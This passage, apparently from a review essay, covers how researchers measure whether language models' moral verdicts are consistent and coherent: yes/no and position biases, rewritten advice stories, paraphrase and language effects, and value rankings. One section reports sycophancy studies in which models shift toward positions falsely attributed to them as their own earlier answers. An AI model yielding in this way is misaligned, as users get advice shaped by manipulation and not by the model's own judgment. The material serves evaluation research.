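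Next comes the flip pair, two questions that pose the same decision but swap what "yes" means. One asks "Do you approve of telling her you love the scarf?" and the other "Do you oppose telling her you love the scarf?". Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model endorses the lie when "yes" endorses it, and *p*₋ the probability that it endorses the lie when "no" does. Note that *p*₋ is the rate of answering "no, I don't oppose it". Huang then computes

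z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

If the format raises one probability by as much as it lowers the other, its effect cancels in *z*, which estimates the model's stance on a scale from −1 to 1. *b* measures the format's effect, because the stance cancels there.

Suppose an update changes a model's answers about the scarf as follows.

| | Says it approves (*p*₊) | Says it doesn't oppose (*p*₋) | *z* | *b* |
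|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| After | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

A tester who asked only whether the model approves of white lies would report that support fell by 30 points after the update, while one who asked only whether it opposes them would report that support rose by 30 points. The stance estimate is 0.2 both before and after the update. The clearest change is that the model has lost a strong tendency to answer "yes".

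Comparisons that use one question form are open to this mistake. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether, in the trolley problem, to pull the lever that diverts a runaway tram so that it kills one person and spares several. GPT-4o answered "yes" 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. Without the reversed question, *p*₋ could be anything from 0 to 1, so *z* could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.42 for GPT-4o and from −0.01 to 0.99 for o1-mini. Because these ranges overlap, the two models could have the same stance on these figures alone, although o1-mini may well give more weight to outcomes.

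### Position, word and verdict

A model's pull towards "no" may be a pull towards whatever the prompt prints last, since prompts usually offer "yes or no" in that order. Huang therefore ran every flip pair in both orders. Write *d*₁ for the value of *b* when the prompt offers "yes or no", and *d*₂ for its value when the prompt offers "no or yes". Then

position effect = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

word effect = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

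The two add up to *d*₁, the gap an ordinary test would find. A bias towards a position in the prompt changes sign when the order changes, so adding the results from both orders cancels it and leaves the bias towards a word.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its thinking mode off had the largest ordinary gap in the study, −0.91. A value so close to −1 means that the model answered "no" to nearly everything, whether the question was about approving or opposing. The word accounted for −0.70 of the gap and the position for −0.21. By the formulas above, offering "no" first would have nearly halved the apparent bias, to about −0.49. The exact values are less certain because Huang could decode fewer complete sets of answers than planned for this configuration, but a bias this large is hard to doubt.

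Apart from the effects of order and wording, a model might favour "yes" because it leans towards affirming things, however the answer is expressed. To test for this, Huang let the letters A and B stand for yes and no, and independently varied the verb, the meaning of each letter and the order of the options. Huang calls any preference for the affirmative answer that remains after balancing these factors "verdict attachment". For Sonnet 4.5 it was +0.04, with an interval that included zero, so that model's bias came almost entirely from surface form.

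GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, had the opposite profile when it ran without reasoning. Its ordinary yes-no gap was −0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero, but its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest in the study. The ordinary format always changes the word and the verdict together, so a pull away from the word "yes" presumably cancelled the pull towards the affirmative verdict. A tester who relied on reversed questions alone would have ranked Luna among the best models and Sonnet 4.5 as the worst.

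Luna's attachment also appeared with several other sets of labels, but all of those questions swapped the single word "approve" for "oppose". When Huang instead rewrote the whole question to ask about one course of action and then its alternative, the attachment shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, and the intervals included zero. Luna's +0.42 may therefore reflect how the model handles the word "oppose" more than any general tendency to affirm.

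Reasoning did not reliably remove these effects. It moved Sonnet 4.5's gap 0.70 closer to zero, but Luna's gap barely changed (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09) as its reasoning effort went from none to low to high. Over the same settings, Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 to +0.22, which a tester who tracked only the gap would have missed.

Huang found no ordering by release date or size, so there is no standard correction to subtract from a new model's answers. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) reached a similar conclusion using questions unrelated to ethics. GPT-3 chose the option labelled B in 64% of cases, and Llama 3.1 did so in 77%. Asking for a justification weakened GPT-4's bias towards the first option but strengthened GPT-3's. They conclude that looking for the least biased prompt may be futile, because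 each version may respond to a prompt differently. A before-and-after test therefore needs to balance the question forms for both versions, since a wording that was neutral for the old model may not be neutral for the new one.

A bias toward one answer option can also look like a moral priority. Oh and Demberg re-examined the Moral Machine dilemmas about self-driving cars and found that an earlier data set had distributed the victims' features unevenly between "Case 1" and "Case 2". If a model always answered "Case 1", and Case 1 spared the younger group 60% of the time, the model would appear to prefer the young even though it ignored age. When Oh and Demberg balanced the data, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several features and seemed to choose at random. The models still remained accurate across rewordings when the scenario involved no dilemma.

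### Why a small format effect can mislead

A model that is certain about a case will probably give the same verdict however anyone asks, and one that is torn may go either way. Huang captures this with a formula that predicts both answers in a flip pair:

p± = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is the stance from the graded ruler. The susceptibility *m* is how far the format shifts the model, in units of stance. The decisiveness parameter *s* sets how sharply the answers switch as the stance crosses the tipping point. When *s* is small, a small change in stance near that point takes the model from almost never endorsing a course of action to almost always endorsing it.

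A model with *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.1 endorses the act 88% of the time in one form and 12% in the other when its stance on the dilemma is 0. When its stance is 0.8, it endorses the act more than 99% of the time in both forms. A test made up only of dilemmas where the model's stance is that strong would find almost no bias, even though the model is just as susceptible to the wording.

Three of Huang's configurations had format effects near zero, but the fits suggest robustness in only one of them. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning seemed robust because 17 of the 18 dilemmas were near its tipping point, where a bias would have shown, and *m* was only −0.03. For Gemini 3 Flash, only three dilemmas were near the tipping point, and the fit indicated two sizeable pulls in opposite directions. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning switched so abruptly (*s* = 0.03) that its susceptibility could not be determined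 from the data.

An update that only makes a model more decisive could therefore appear to remove its format bias. The bias would remain in cases closer to the new tipping point, which may include the ones users find hard.

In the scarf example, the formula implies that removing only the pull towards "yes" would have moved both probabilities from their pre-update values to about 66%. They were 60% after the update, so the stance has weakened slightly or the model has become less decisive, even though *z* is the same. Using *z* removes nearly all of the false 30-point fall and is a good guide to which way a model leans, but a tester who cares about small changes should also use the graded ruler.

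### Letting the model answer in its own words

If a forced "yes" or "no" distorts the answer, one remedy is to let the model answer freely. Huang also had the models read each dilemma and state in their own words the single course they would take. A judge model then recorded the chosen course, or that the answer didn't clearly commit to one. Judges from two model families both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and never assigned the same answer to opposite courses. The results correlated well with the graded ruler (a median of 0.87), and equally well with the stance estimated from balanced yes-or-no questions.

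That agreement between three quite different methods is probably the best evidence that current models have stable leanings on particular dilemmas. But it covers only familiar dilemmas with fixed texts, and it doesn't show whether a model's leanings on different dilemmas are consistent with one another. Huang also recorded a change in a model's behaviour while its name stayed the same, so a test of either version needs to include the date it was run.

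Repeating the same question would not have revealed most of this. In 40% of the cases where Huang repeated a ruler question, the model gave the same rating every time, and in the median configuration, random variation between repeats accounted for about a tenth of the variation between forms. The noise floor, which is how much an unchanged model's answers vary when the same question is repeated, can be close to zero even when the answer depends heavily on the question's form.

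### Telling the same story differently

People who ask for advice usually tell a story rather than offer a choice of options, and they may tell it badly. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. Four other models each judged the original posts three times and the rewritten posts once, giving 129,156 judgments of rewritten posts. The models could find the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one at fault, or give no verdict.

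Surface edits removed a sentence, or changed or added an irrelevant detail, such as the weather. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the first or third person without the forum's language. Persuasion edits added a short cue, such as a remark that friends think the narrator overreacted. In a further experiment, van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied the evaluation protocol, or how the prompt sets the task. They asked for an explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to the system prompt, or gave the model the story with no instructions.

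| Share of verdicts that changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise floor | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Surface edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Point-of-view edits | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Persuasion edits | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Explanation first | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
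| Instructions in system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
| No instructions | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond the noise floor, which ranges from 4% to 13%. This is too generous to the models. For GPT-4.1, surface edits changed nearly twice as many verdicts as the noise floor. The noise floor is also on a different scale from the other rows, because it counts every story on which three runs failed to agree unanimously, whereas a flip means that a single new verdict differs from the majority of those three. Consider a model that gives its less common answer one time in ten. Three runs will disagree 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³), but a fourth run will differ from the majority only about 12% of the time. On a comparable scale, the noise floor would probably be about half as high or lower, and surface edits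 would exceed it for most of the models. The effect is still small, and one of the edits does delete a whole sentence, which could sometimes matter.

Most of the large effect of point of view must come from something other than the change of narrator. Retelling a story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, but rewriting it in the first person, which the original posts already used, still changed 21.3%. The rewriting also removed the forum's slang and replaced its usual closing question with "Am I at fault?". A model that has read many of these threads may have learned how the forum's readers tend to rule, and may apply this less when a story no longer looks like a post from the forum.

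Verdicts on some stories changed much more easily than on others. In one story, the narrator makes tea for his girlfriend, who gets severe anxiety from caffeine, and upsets her by asking whether she is sure she wants Earl Grey. The original ended with him asking whether he was wrong to question her decision, and three of the four models found no one at fault. The persuasion edit, meant to win the models over, replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," and three of the four models then blamed him. Across the whole data set, self-justification of this kind raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

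Verdicts were generally more likely to flip when the model's answers to the original story also varied. This fits Huang's finding that format matters most near the tipping point. Two versions of a model may therefore differ in flip rate on a set of test stories only because fewer of those stories are difficult for the new version.

### Instructions around the story

Changing the protocol had large effects even on unedited posts. The protocol figures in the table come from 100 such posts. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, against a noise floor of 3.9%, but only 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

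van Nuenen and Sachdeva say that protocol matters more than anything else they varied. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they drew equal numbers of stories from each of four verdict categories for the protocol experiment. In the full data set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. An ordinary mix of posts would probably have produced fewer flips.

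Removing the instructions changed both the verdicts and the kind of answer models gave. Models blamed the narrator in 38.2% of cases when they had to give a verdict first, but in only 9.2% when they received the bare story. In 21% of the unstructured answers they assigned no blame, and they typically offered support and practical advice. Such answers are hard to categorize, which accounts for some of the 55% flip rate. Two human annotators agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time, though they agreed 89% of the time on whether the answer blamed the narrator.

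This seems to conflict with Huang's result that free text matches the other methods. The likely explanation is that Huang told the models to choose one course of action, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva let them respond as they would to an ordinary user. A model can have a stable leaning that appears in its answers only when it is asked for a judgment. Huang's method is better for measuring whether the model's judgment has changed, but it could entirely miss a change in the advice users get, because an update might make a model include criticism that it used to leave out.

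Reasoning models also change their verdicts when the question is put differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and 19.4% of verdicts flipped in the protocol experiment. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, but every configuration in Huang's much more recent panel also had at least one measurable format effect.

### Consistency under paraphrase

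In *SaGE* (Semantic Graph Entropy), Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this kind of consistency with a single number. They took 10,000 moral questions, had a model write five paraphrases of each, and collected answers from 11 models. For each question and answer, a model then wrote a rule of thumb, a short general principle the answer seemed to follow. A consistent model should follow the same rule whichever paraphrase it receives.

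Bonagiri and colleagues compared the rules by turning each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar sentences get similar numbers. They treated the five rules for a question as points in a network, measured how similar each was to the others, and gave each a share of the total similarity. They then calculated the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread, scaled it by the average similarity between rules, and used the result in the final score. Higher scores mean greater consistency. The shares will be nearly equal whenever the five rules are about equally similar to one another, even if none of them is very similar, so differences in the score probably come mostly from the average similarity.

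Comparing the answers directly gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the best consistency score, 0.681, and GPT-4 a slightly lower 0.641. Comparing the rules of thumb gave 0.478 and 0.438. Bonagiri and colleagues concluded that even the best models of the time were morally inconsistent. Their measure tracked people's judgments of whether two answers meant the same thing better than the alternatives they tried, but the correlation was only 0.56 for answers and 0.59 for rules.

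Their temperature experiment remains more useful than the scores. When they asked the same question five times, answers became less consistent as the temperature rose, as expected. When they asked five paraphrases of a question, temperature made almost no difference to consistency. Rewording evidently caused variation that had little to do with random sampling, so a tester cannot remove it by setting the temperature to zero.

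However, SaGE is a poor tool for detecting a change of framework. A model that always approves of white lies and one that always condemns them could both score highly, so an update could reverse every verdict and leave the score unchanged. The score is also sensitive to style, because answers in a varied style will look less similar than answers in a uniform one. And the rules of thumb depend on the model that writes them. In one example from the prompt Bonagiri and colleagues used, someone asks when a losing battle is worth fighting and is told that it never is. The rule of thumb given is that cowardice saves you from fights you can't win, which adds a vice the answer didn't mention.

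In a simpler test of newer models, rewording the dilemmas moved the answers a little without rearranging the models' priorities. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, reworded some of their dilemmas twice and had models answer on a scale from 1 to 7. A model's most likely answer was the same across all three wordings in only 50–75% of dilemmas. But when the dilemmas were ordered by how far the model leaned towards one side, the order hardly changed between wordings (the correlations were at least 0.87). A tester comparing two versions of a model may therefore get more reliable results from the order of cases than from individual verdicts.

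### When the prompt contains an opposing view

Wang and Koch mainly studied when a model gives up its position after being shown a different one, and rewording checks were a side issue. They tested eight models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 78 dilemmas. For most of the models, they could read the probability of each answer on a scale from 1 to 7, which shows movement even when the most likely answer stays the same.

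In one experiment, Wang and Koch reminded each model of its earlier answer and presented an argument for a position one to six points away. Models moved 30–50% of the way towards positions up to two points away, but only 7–24% of the way towards positions at least four points away. Sonnet 4.5 never moved towards the proposed position in 157 trials at those larger distances. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception, and accommodated distant views more. The effect of distance remained largely intact when Wang and Koch accounted for how persuasive the arguments were, which suggests that it wasn't mainly due to worse arguments for extreme positions.

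They also held the position fixed and varied whose it was. In some prompts, they falsely told the model that its previous answer had been, for example, 2. In others, they told it that some people find that position reasonable. GPT-4o came to prefer the planted position to its original one 90% of the time when told it was its own, and 29% of the time when told that some people find it reasonable. The word "your" accounted for most of that difference. The five models that Wang and Koch class as newer came to prefer the planted position only 12–42% of the time when told it was their own.

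In a last experiment, Wang and Koch placed a model in a discussion with three copies of itself, which argued for assigned positions. Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, the two weakest models, lost confidence steadily as more copies disagreed. The five stronger models held their position against two opponents if they had one ally, and only some gave way when all three disagreed. Wang and Koch acknowledge that the stronger models also tend to be newer, so they can't tell whether capability or more recent training explains the difference.

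If a tester questions GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 in the middle of long conversations that contain earlier answers and the user's opinions, their verdicts could differ because the models started from different positions, or because GPT-5.4 is less easily swayed by what it reads about its earlier answers. Developers have been trying to make models less sycophantic, so we should expect old and new versions to differ in how easily they are swayed. The tester therefore needs to record the verdict in a fresh conversation and how it changes as the conversation continues. If the fresh verdicts match and the later ones do not, the update has changed how the model responds to disagreement, but there is no sign yet that it weighs kindness or honesty differently.

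### Which rewordings should leave a verdict alone?

Not every flip in these studies is an inconsistency. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva distinguish edits that preserve the dilemma from edits that add something to it. A good adviser should ignore the order of the options, the labels A and B, the position of the instructions and the weather on the day of the argument, but should sometimes change their mind on reading that the narrator has reacted this way before. A pattern of outbursts is relevant to whether someone is at fault, so a model that gave the same verdict with and without it would be consistent but would have overlooked that evidence.

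One practical way to sort the edits is by whether a thoughtful person could cite the change as a reason for a different verdict. "You did this to her last month too" is a reason, while "You listed the lie first" is not. "Your friends agree with you" is a weak reason, since the friends may have seen something the story leaves out or may just be loyal. Moving towards an opposing argument isn't a fault in itself, because the argument can contain excellent reasons, but moving further because the prompt falsely attributes the argument to the model is a fault.

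Some edits that look harmless are hard to classify. "Approve" and "oppose", for example, are not perfect opposites, because someone with no view on the scarf could honestly answer "no" to both questions. Huang assumes they are opposites. The high rate of clear decisions in free text suggests that indifference isn't the main explanation for the large effects. But the weaker result for Luna when Huang rewrote the whole question shows that the choice of verb can matter, so it is safer to reverse a question in more than one way.

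It is also unclear whether point of view should affect the verdict. The facts are the same whether a man tells the story of the tea himself or someone else tells it about him, so arguably the verdict on who was at fault should be the same too. But people leave things out when they describe their own quarrels, and a reader may reasonably trust a neutral account more. The man's remark that he did nothing wrong raises a similar problem. It might make him seem less considerate, but it has no bearing on whether it was wrong to ask about the Earl Grey ten minutes earlier. Asking the model to judge the act and not the person would remove some of this ambiguity.

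A fall in the flip rate means different things for the two kinds of edit. If the flip rate under reordered options falls from 20% to 5%, the new version is more consistent, provided that it hasn't just become more decisive on those cases. If the flip rate under persuasion edits falls by the same amount, the new version may have become harder to manipulate, or it may have stopped taking account of evidence about the people involved. To tell these apart, a tester could write pairs of additions that sound alike but differ in substance. For example, adding "She had asked me to remind her" should help the man with the tea, but adding "I don't think I did anything wrong" should not.

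## Do a model's moral judgments form a coherent framework?

A model could give steady answers to every dilemma and still have no moral framework. Suppose it always approves of lying about an ugly scarf and always condemns lying about a clumsy wedding speech, however the questions are worded. It is hard to think of a weighting of kindness and honesty that would explain both judgments. Huang's yes-no study found fairly stable leanings on single dilemmas in recent models, but the evidence on whether those leanings form a coherent framework is much more mixed.

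### Contradictions in modal logic

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for contradictions between a model's answers within one school of moral philosophy, and reported rates of up to 78%. They wrote four scenarios. In one, a woman with late-stage dementia wakes every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. In another, a library manager must choose between a few busy branches and many small ones. For each scenario they wrote three prompts each in the spirit of deontology, utilitarianism (the form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest overall well-being) and virtue ethics, without naming the theories. Each prompt gave the scenario, added a sentence of moral argument and asked "Is this morally correct?" Three small open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B,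 each answered all 36 prompts once.

Human annotators and software agents built on Google's Gemini then translated the answers into modal logic, which adds symbols to ordinary logic for what is necessary or possible and, in one variant, for what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. If one answer translates as "lying is forbidden" and another as "lying is permitted", they contradict each other. Three answers make three pairs, and the contradiction rate is the share of pairs that contradict.

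The 78% comes from the deontological prompts about the woman with dementia, where seven of nine pairs conflicted across the three models. Some of the published averages don't match the cells they summarise, but the cells add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%. Those seven conflicts make up more than a third of the total.

Many of the conflicts also look doubtful. Llama wrote in one answer that the morality of the lie depends on motivations and consequences, and in another that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother from harm. Nokhiz and colleagues translate these as "M if and only if B" and "M if and only if W", and count a conflict because B and W mean different things. But these statements don't contradict each other, because both hold when M, B and W are all true. GPT-OSS defended the lie in all three of its answers, so someone asking what to tell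 their mother would have received the same advice each time. Its contradictions are about how to interpret Kant, whose ethics it described as forbidding every lie in one answer and as allowing this one in another.

The method can also miss a real reversal. In the deontological library prompts, Llama first said favouring the busy branches was more defensible, then called an even distribution the justifiable solution, then favoured the busy branches again. A library manager would have got opposite advice depending on which prompt they sent. The published rate for this case is zero, presumably because two policies can both be "justifiable" without logically contradicting each other.

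The prompts in each set differ in more than surface phrasing, contrary to Nokhiz and colleagues' description. One condemns the lie as a breach of a universal duty, another describes telling the truth as rigid rule-following, and each then asks whether "this" is correct. A coherent adviser should still recommend the same action, so the prompts do test something, probably resistance to a loaded description. But with one answer per prompt, we can't tell how much of the disagreement is chance. The 78% deserves little weight, and the library answers are better evidence of incoherence than the figure in the abstract, at least for a model of that size.

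### Do the reasons follow one theory?

A model might reach compatible verdicts through incompatible reasoning. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B work through 1,200 benchmark scenarios in four steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate from multiple perspectives, and form a judgment. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories. These were Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, contractualism (which grounds morality in principles nobody could reasonably reject) and contractarianism (which grounds it in rules that self-interested bargainers would accept). The theory with the most points changed between consecutive steps 55.4–57.7% of the time. The same theory led at all four steps in only 16.4–17.8% of answers.

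These switches are weak evidence of inconsistency because the measure reacts to very small differences. The leading theory at a step most often got about 35 of the 100 points, so a change from 35 points for duty and 30 for outcomes to the reverse counts as a switch. The third instruction also strongly encourages a switch, and utilitarianism rose at that step in all three models. If the leading theory at each step were picked at random from the three most common, it would change 67% of the time and stay the same throughout in about 4% of answers. The models were steadier than that, though their rate of change was not far below 67%.

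Switching between frameworks also doesn't have to mean incoherence. The toy model that weighs the hurt a lie avoids against the deception it involves follows one fixed rule. A faithful explanation of that rule would discuss the hurt, which is scored as utilitarian, and then the deception, which is scored as deontological. Most people who think about whether to tell a white lie also consider both.

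Huang and colleagues also forced six OpenAI models to stick to one theory. Agreement with the benchmarks' labels fell from 60.8% to 53.4%, which they take as a sign that drawing on several theories helps. Part of the drop may come from the design, because the lower figure is an average over all five theories, and some of them may fit the labels badly. They also found, more worryingly, that answers with unstable reasoning were 1.29 times as susceptible to persuasion. Perhaps models switch theories often when a case is hard for them to decide, and the switching would then be better evidence about the case than about the model's ethics.

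The reasons a model gives also depend on whether it gives them before or after it chooses. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, tested models on 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car that can save only one of two groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the models' reasons into eight consequentialist kinds, such as saving the most lives, and eight deontological kinds, such as treating everyone as equal. The share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones averaged 0.05 when models reasoned before choosing and 0.23 when they chose first and then explained.

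Whether models reasoned or chose first affected their choices as well as their reasons. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first. The two sets of reasons therefore belong to partly different decisions, so a difference between them doesn't show that the later explanations misreport the earlier reasoning. Models talked more about outcomes when they chose first, even though they saved fewer people in that condition. Reasons given before the choice correlated more strongly with how often a model saved the larger group. A tester who wants to compare the reasoning of two versions should ask both for reasons first, or at least use the same order for both.

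Samway and colleagues found that every model gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size than when they were equal. The number of lives can be a reason to choose one group over the other only when the groups differ in size, so a model with a perfectly coherent framework should also show this pattern, and it probably isn't a sign of inconsistency.

### Verdicts with thinking switched on and off

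Moral verdicts seem steadier than the ethical theories models cite for them. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five recent models 100 scenarios with the provider's thinking mode off (or, for Gemini, at its minimum) and then on, without changing the weights. Each model answered three times per condition, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. The models also chose the ethical theory behind their answer from six options.

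| | Verdict changed | Named theory changed | Average thinking, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Much of the change in the named theory may be chance. When Madur repeated a question in the same mode, the named theory varied on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode, while the verdict varied on 0 to 7. The theory label also has six options, so it can change in more ways than a yes-or-no verdict. And the prompt asked for the verdict before the theory, so the label is a kind of after-the-fact explanation, which Samway and colleagues give reason to distrust.

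The low flip rates are some evidence that models have settled views, but the evidence is limited. Claude's thinking averaged 33 tokens, perhaps a sentence or two, which is too short to test properly whether reflection would change its verdicts. Many of the scenarios were also easy. All five models gave the same majority verdict on 79 of them without thinking, and models trained on much the same text could agree on those by repeating standard answers.

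On the other 21 scenarios, the average number of model pairs that agreed, out of ten, rose from 5.4 without thinking to 6.7 with it. But Madur selected those scenarios because the models had disagreed on them without thinking, so some of the rise would probably have appeared in a second test even without thinking.

In other parts of the study, each model gave the same verdict to both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases. But when Madur varied only personal details of the people involved, such as their race, religion or occupation, DeepSeek changed its verdict in three of ten scenarios with thinking off and in one with thinking on.

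### One dilemma in six languages

Translating a dilemma should not change what is right, unless the new language comes with different social norms. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin et al., 2025) tested 13 open models on moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. On the questions originally written in English, a model's verdict in English differed from its verdict in Spanish on 18% of items, in Russian on 20% and in Chinese on 21%. Verdicts in Arabic and Hindi differed from the English ones more often. Some of this disagreement would presumably also appear if one asked the same question twice in English.

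In one question, someone explains that they no longer exercise with their trainer because she has overworked herself and needs time off. The model accepted this excuse in four languages but rejected it in Arabic, on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train anyone effectively, so there was no point in continuing with her. The rejection looks more like a misreading than a different view of friendship or duty.

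Poor comprehension may explain much of the pattern. Farid and colleagues also used dilemmas that speakers of each language had written and judged themselves. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Models that had picked up Hindi speakers' moral outlook along with the language should have agreed with them more often. In the Qwen family, increasing model size improved scores most in Arabic and Hindi, which also suggests that the smaller models had trouble with those languages, though the Gemma family showed no such trend. An update that improves a model's Hindi could therefore change many of its moral verdicts in Hindi without changing how it weighs moral considerations.

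The explanations differed less across languages than the verdicts did. Farid and colleagues had another model rate Qwen3.5 27B's explanations, and utilitarianism was the most prominent theory in every language except Hindi, where deontology was. The thinking-mode result was the reverse, with stable verdicts and a change in the named theory. Neither pattern is very surprising, because people who hold the same theory can reach different verdicts. Two people can both want to do the most good and disagree about the trainer because they expect different things to happen. A tester who tracked only the named theory could miss a large change in advice, or report a change when the advice was the same.

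### Predicting choices from a ranking of values

If a model has a moral framework, knowing how it resolved some conflicts between values should help us predict how it will resolve others. In an interim write-up on the Alignment Forum, a researcher who signs as Tim tested this with 43,960 questions that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, each of which puts two values in conflict. In one, a volunteer on a police cold case asks how to recover deleted files from a suspect's hard drive, which sets "legal justice" against "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined and told the volunteer to work with the police's own specialists. An automatic grader scored that answer 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing, so it counted as favoring legal justice.

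Tim treated every question as a match between two values and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, the same kind of model that produces chess ratings. Each value gets a rating *r*, and

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Tim added a term for questions whose wording favours one side. For Grok-4, "dramatic craft" had a rating of 3.69 and "narrative restraint" had −3.41, a gap of 7.10, so the formula predicts that dramatic craft wins 99.9% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini, the gap was 1.73, so the predicted rate is 85%.

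Tim then fitted the ratings on a random 90% of the questions and used them to predict the rest, repeating this 50 times. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o, 62.6% for o3 and 62.4% for o4-mini. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The high figures are decent evidence that some models have consistent priorities across many situations. Claude's and Grok's ratings were negatively correlated, whereas they would have been similar if the ratings merely reflected what any helpful answer tends to express. In a small test on 20 pairs of values, the ratings also predicted behaviour in longer conversations better than chance. Tim chose pairs with large gaps for that test, so it provides little evidence about pairs with small gaps.

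A model can have a coherent framework and still produce low accuracy figures. If its choices followed the formula exactly and every gap was 0.5, the favoured value would win 62% of the time, and nobody could predict the choices any better than that. O4-mini may have a coherent ranking in which most values are nearly tied, or it may choose differently in different contexts, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figure. The formula assumes that a value has the same strength in every context and that the preferences contain no cycles, such as preferring honesty to kindness, kindness to loyalty and loyalty to honesty.

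Even the good predictions are mostly about something broader than morality, since the 3,302 values include many like "dramatic craft" and "structured evaluation". The predictions also seem to fail for refusals. Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to each model's favourite values, and this generally didn't change how often the models refused. Tim suspects that training has instilled something like hard rules that override the model's other priorities.

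Tim also points to *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), which sets a stricter standard of coherence. A model's preferences must resemble those of an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent can rank all outcomes without cycles, and it values a gamble at the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes. This is probably too strict a test for a moral framework. Someone who refuses to lie, however much good it would do, has a very clear moral framework but may fail the test because they would reject any gamble that might require a lie. The test could also be too easy to pass, because a model with no view still has to pick one of the two options a tester gives it. If it habitually picks one kind of wording, that habit would look like a consistent value.

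### How coherent are people?

We can say that a friend values honesty even though she once lied about a haircut. A model's contradiction rate means little without a human rate to compare it with. If most people would fail a standard of consistency, a model's failure to meet it is a poor reason to deny that it has a moral framework.

Cheung and colleagues compared models and people directly on one measure, yes-no bias, and found that people have the bias too, but a much weaker one. People's moral judgments can also depend on language. Farid and colleagues cite a 2014 study of people by Costa and colleagues, *Your morals depend on language*, and reviews of what psychologists call the foreign-language effect.

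When people are asked the same question again, their consistency may reflect memory and pride as well as their values. Someone who remembers last week's answer may repeat it to seem consistent, whereas a model in a fresh conversation usually has no record of having answered before.

How consistent we should expect a model to be depends on whether we compare it with a person or a population. Suppose 60% of people in a town approve of the lie about the scarf, 40% don't, and nobody ever changes their mind. A model that reproduced the town's opinions perfectly would approve 60% of the time. If asked twice, it would contradict itself in 48% of cases (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), while every person in the town would be completely consistent. Since models learn from text by millions of people, they may well resemble a town more than a person in this respect.

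### Three readings of the evidence

The most charitable reading is that models have coherent frameworks and researchers measure them badly. This reading has some support, since the contradictions about Kant and the dementia patient mostly disappear when one reads the answers, and a model can mention several theories while following one rule. If it is right, "the framework changed" means that the weights changed, as when the toy model's *a* doubles, and the change should appear wherever the weight matters. A tester who saw the new version become more lenient about gifts could predict what it would say about the coach and the undeserved place in the team, and a few well-chosen cases would reveal much of the change.

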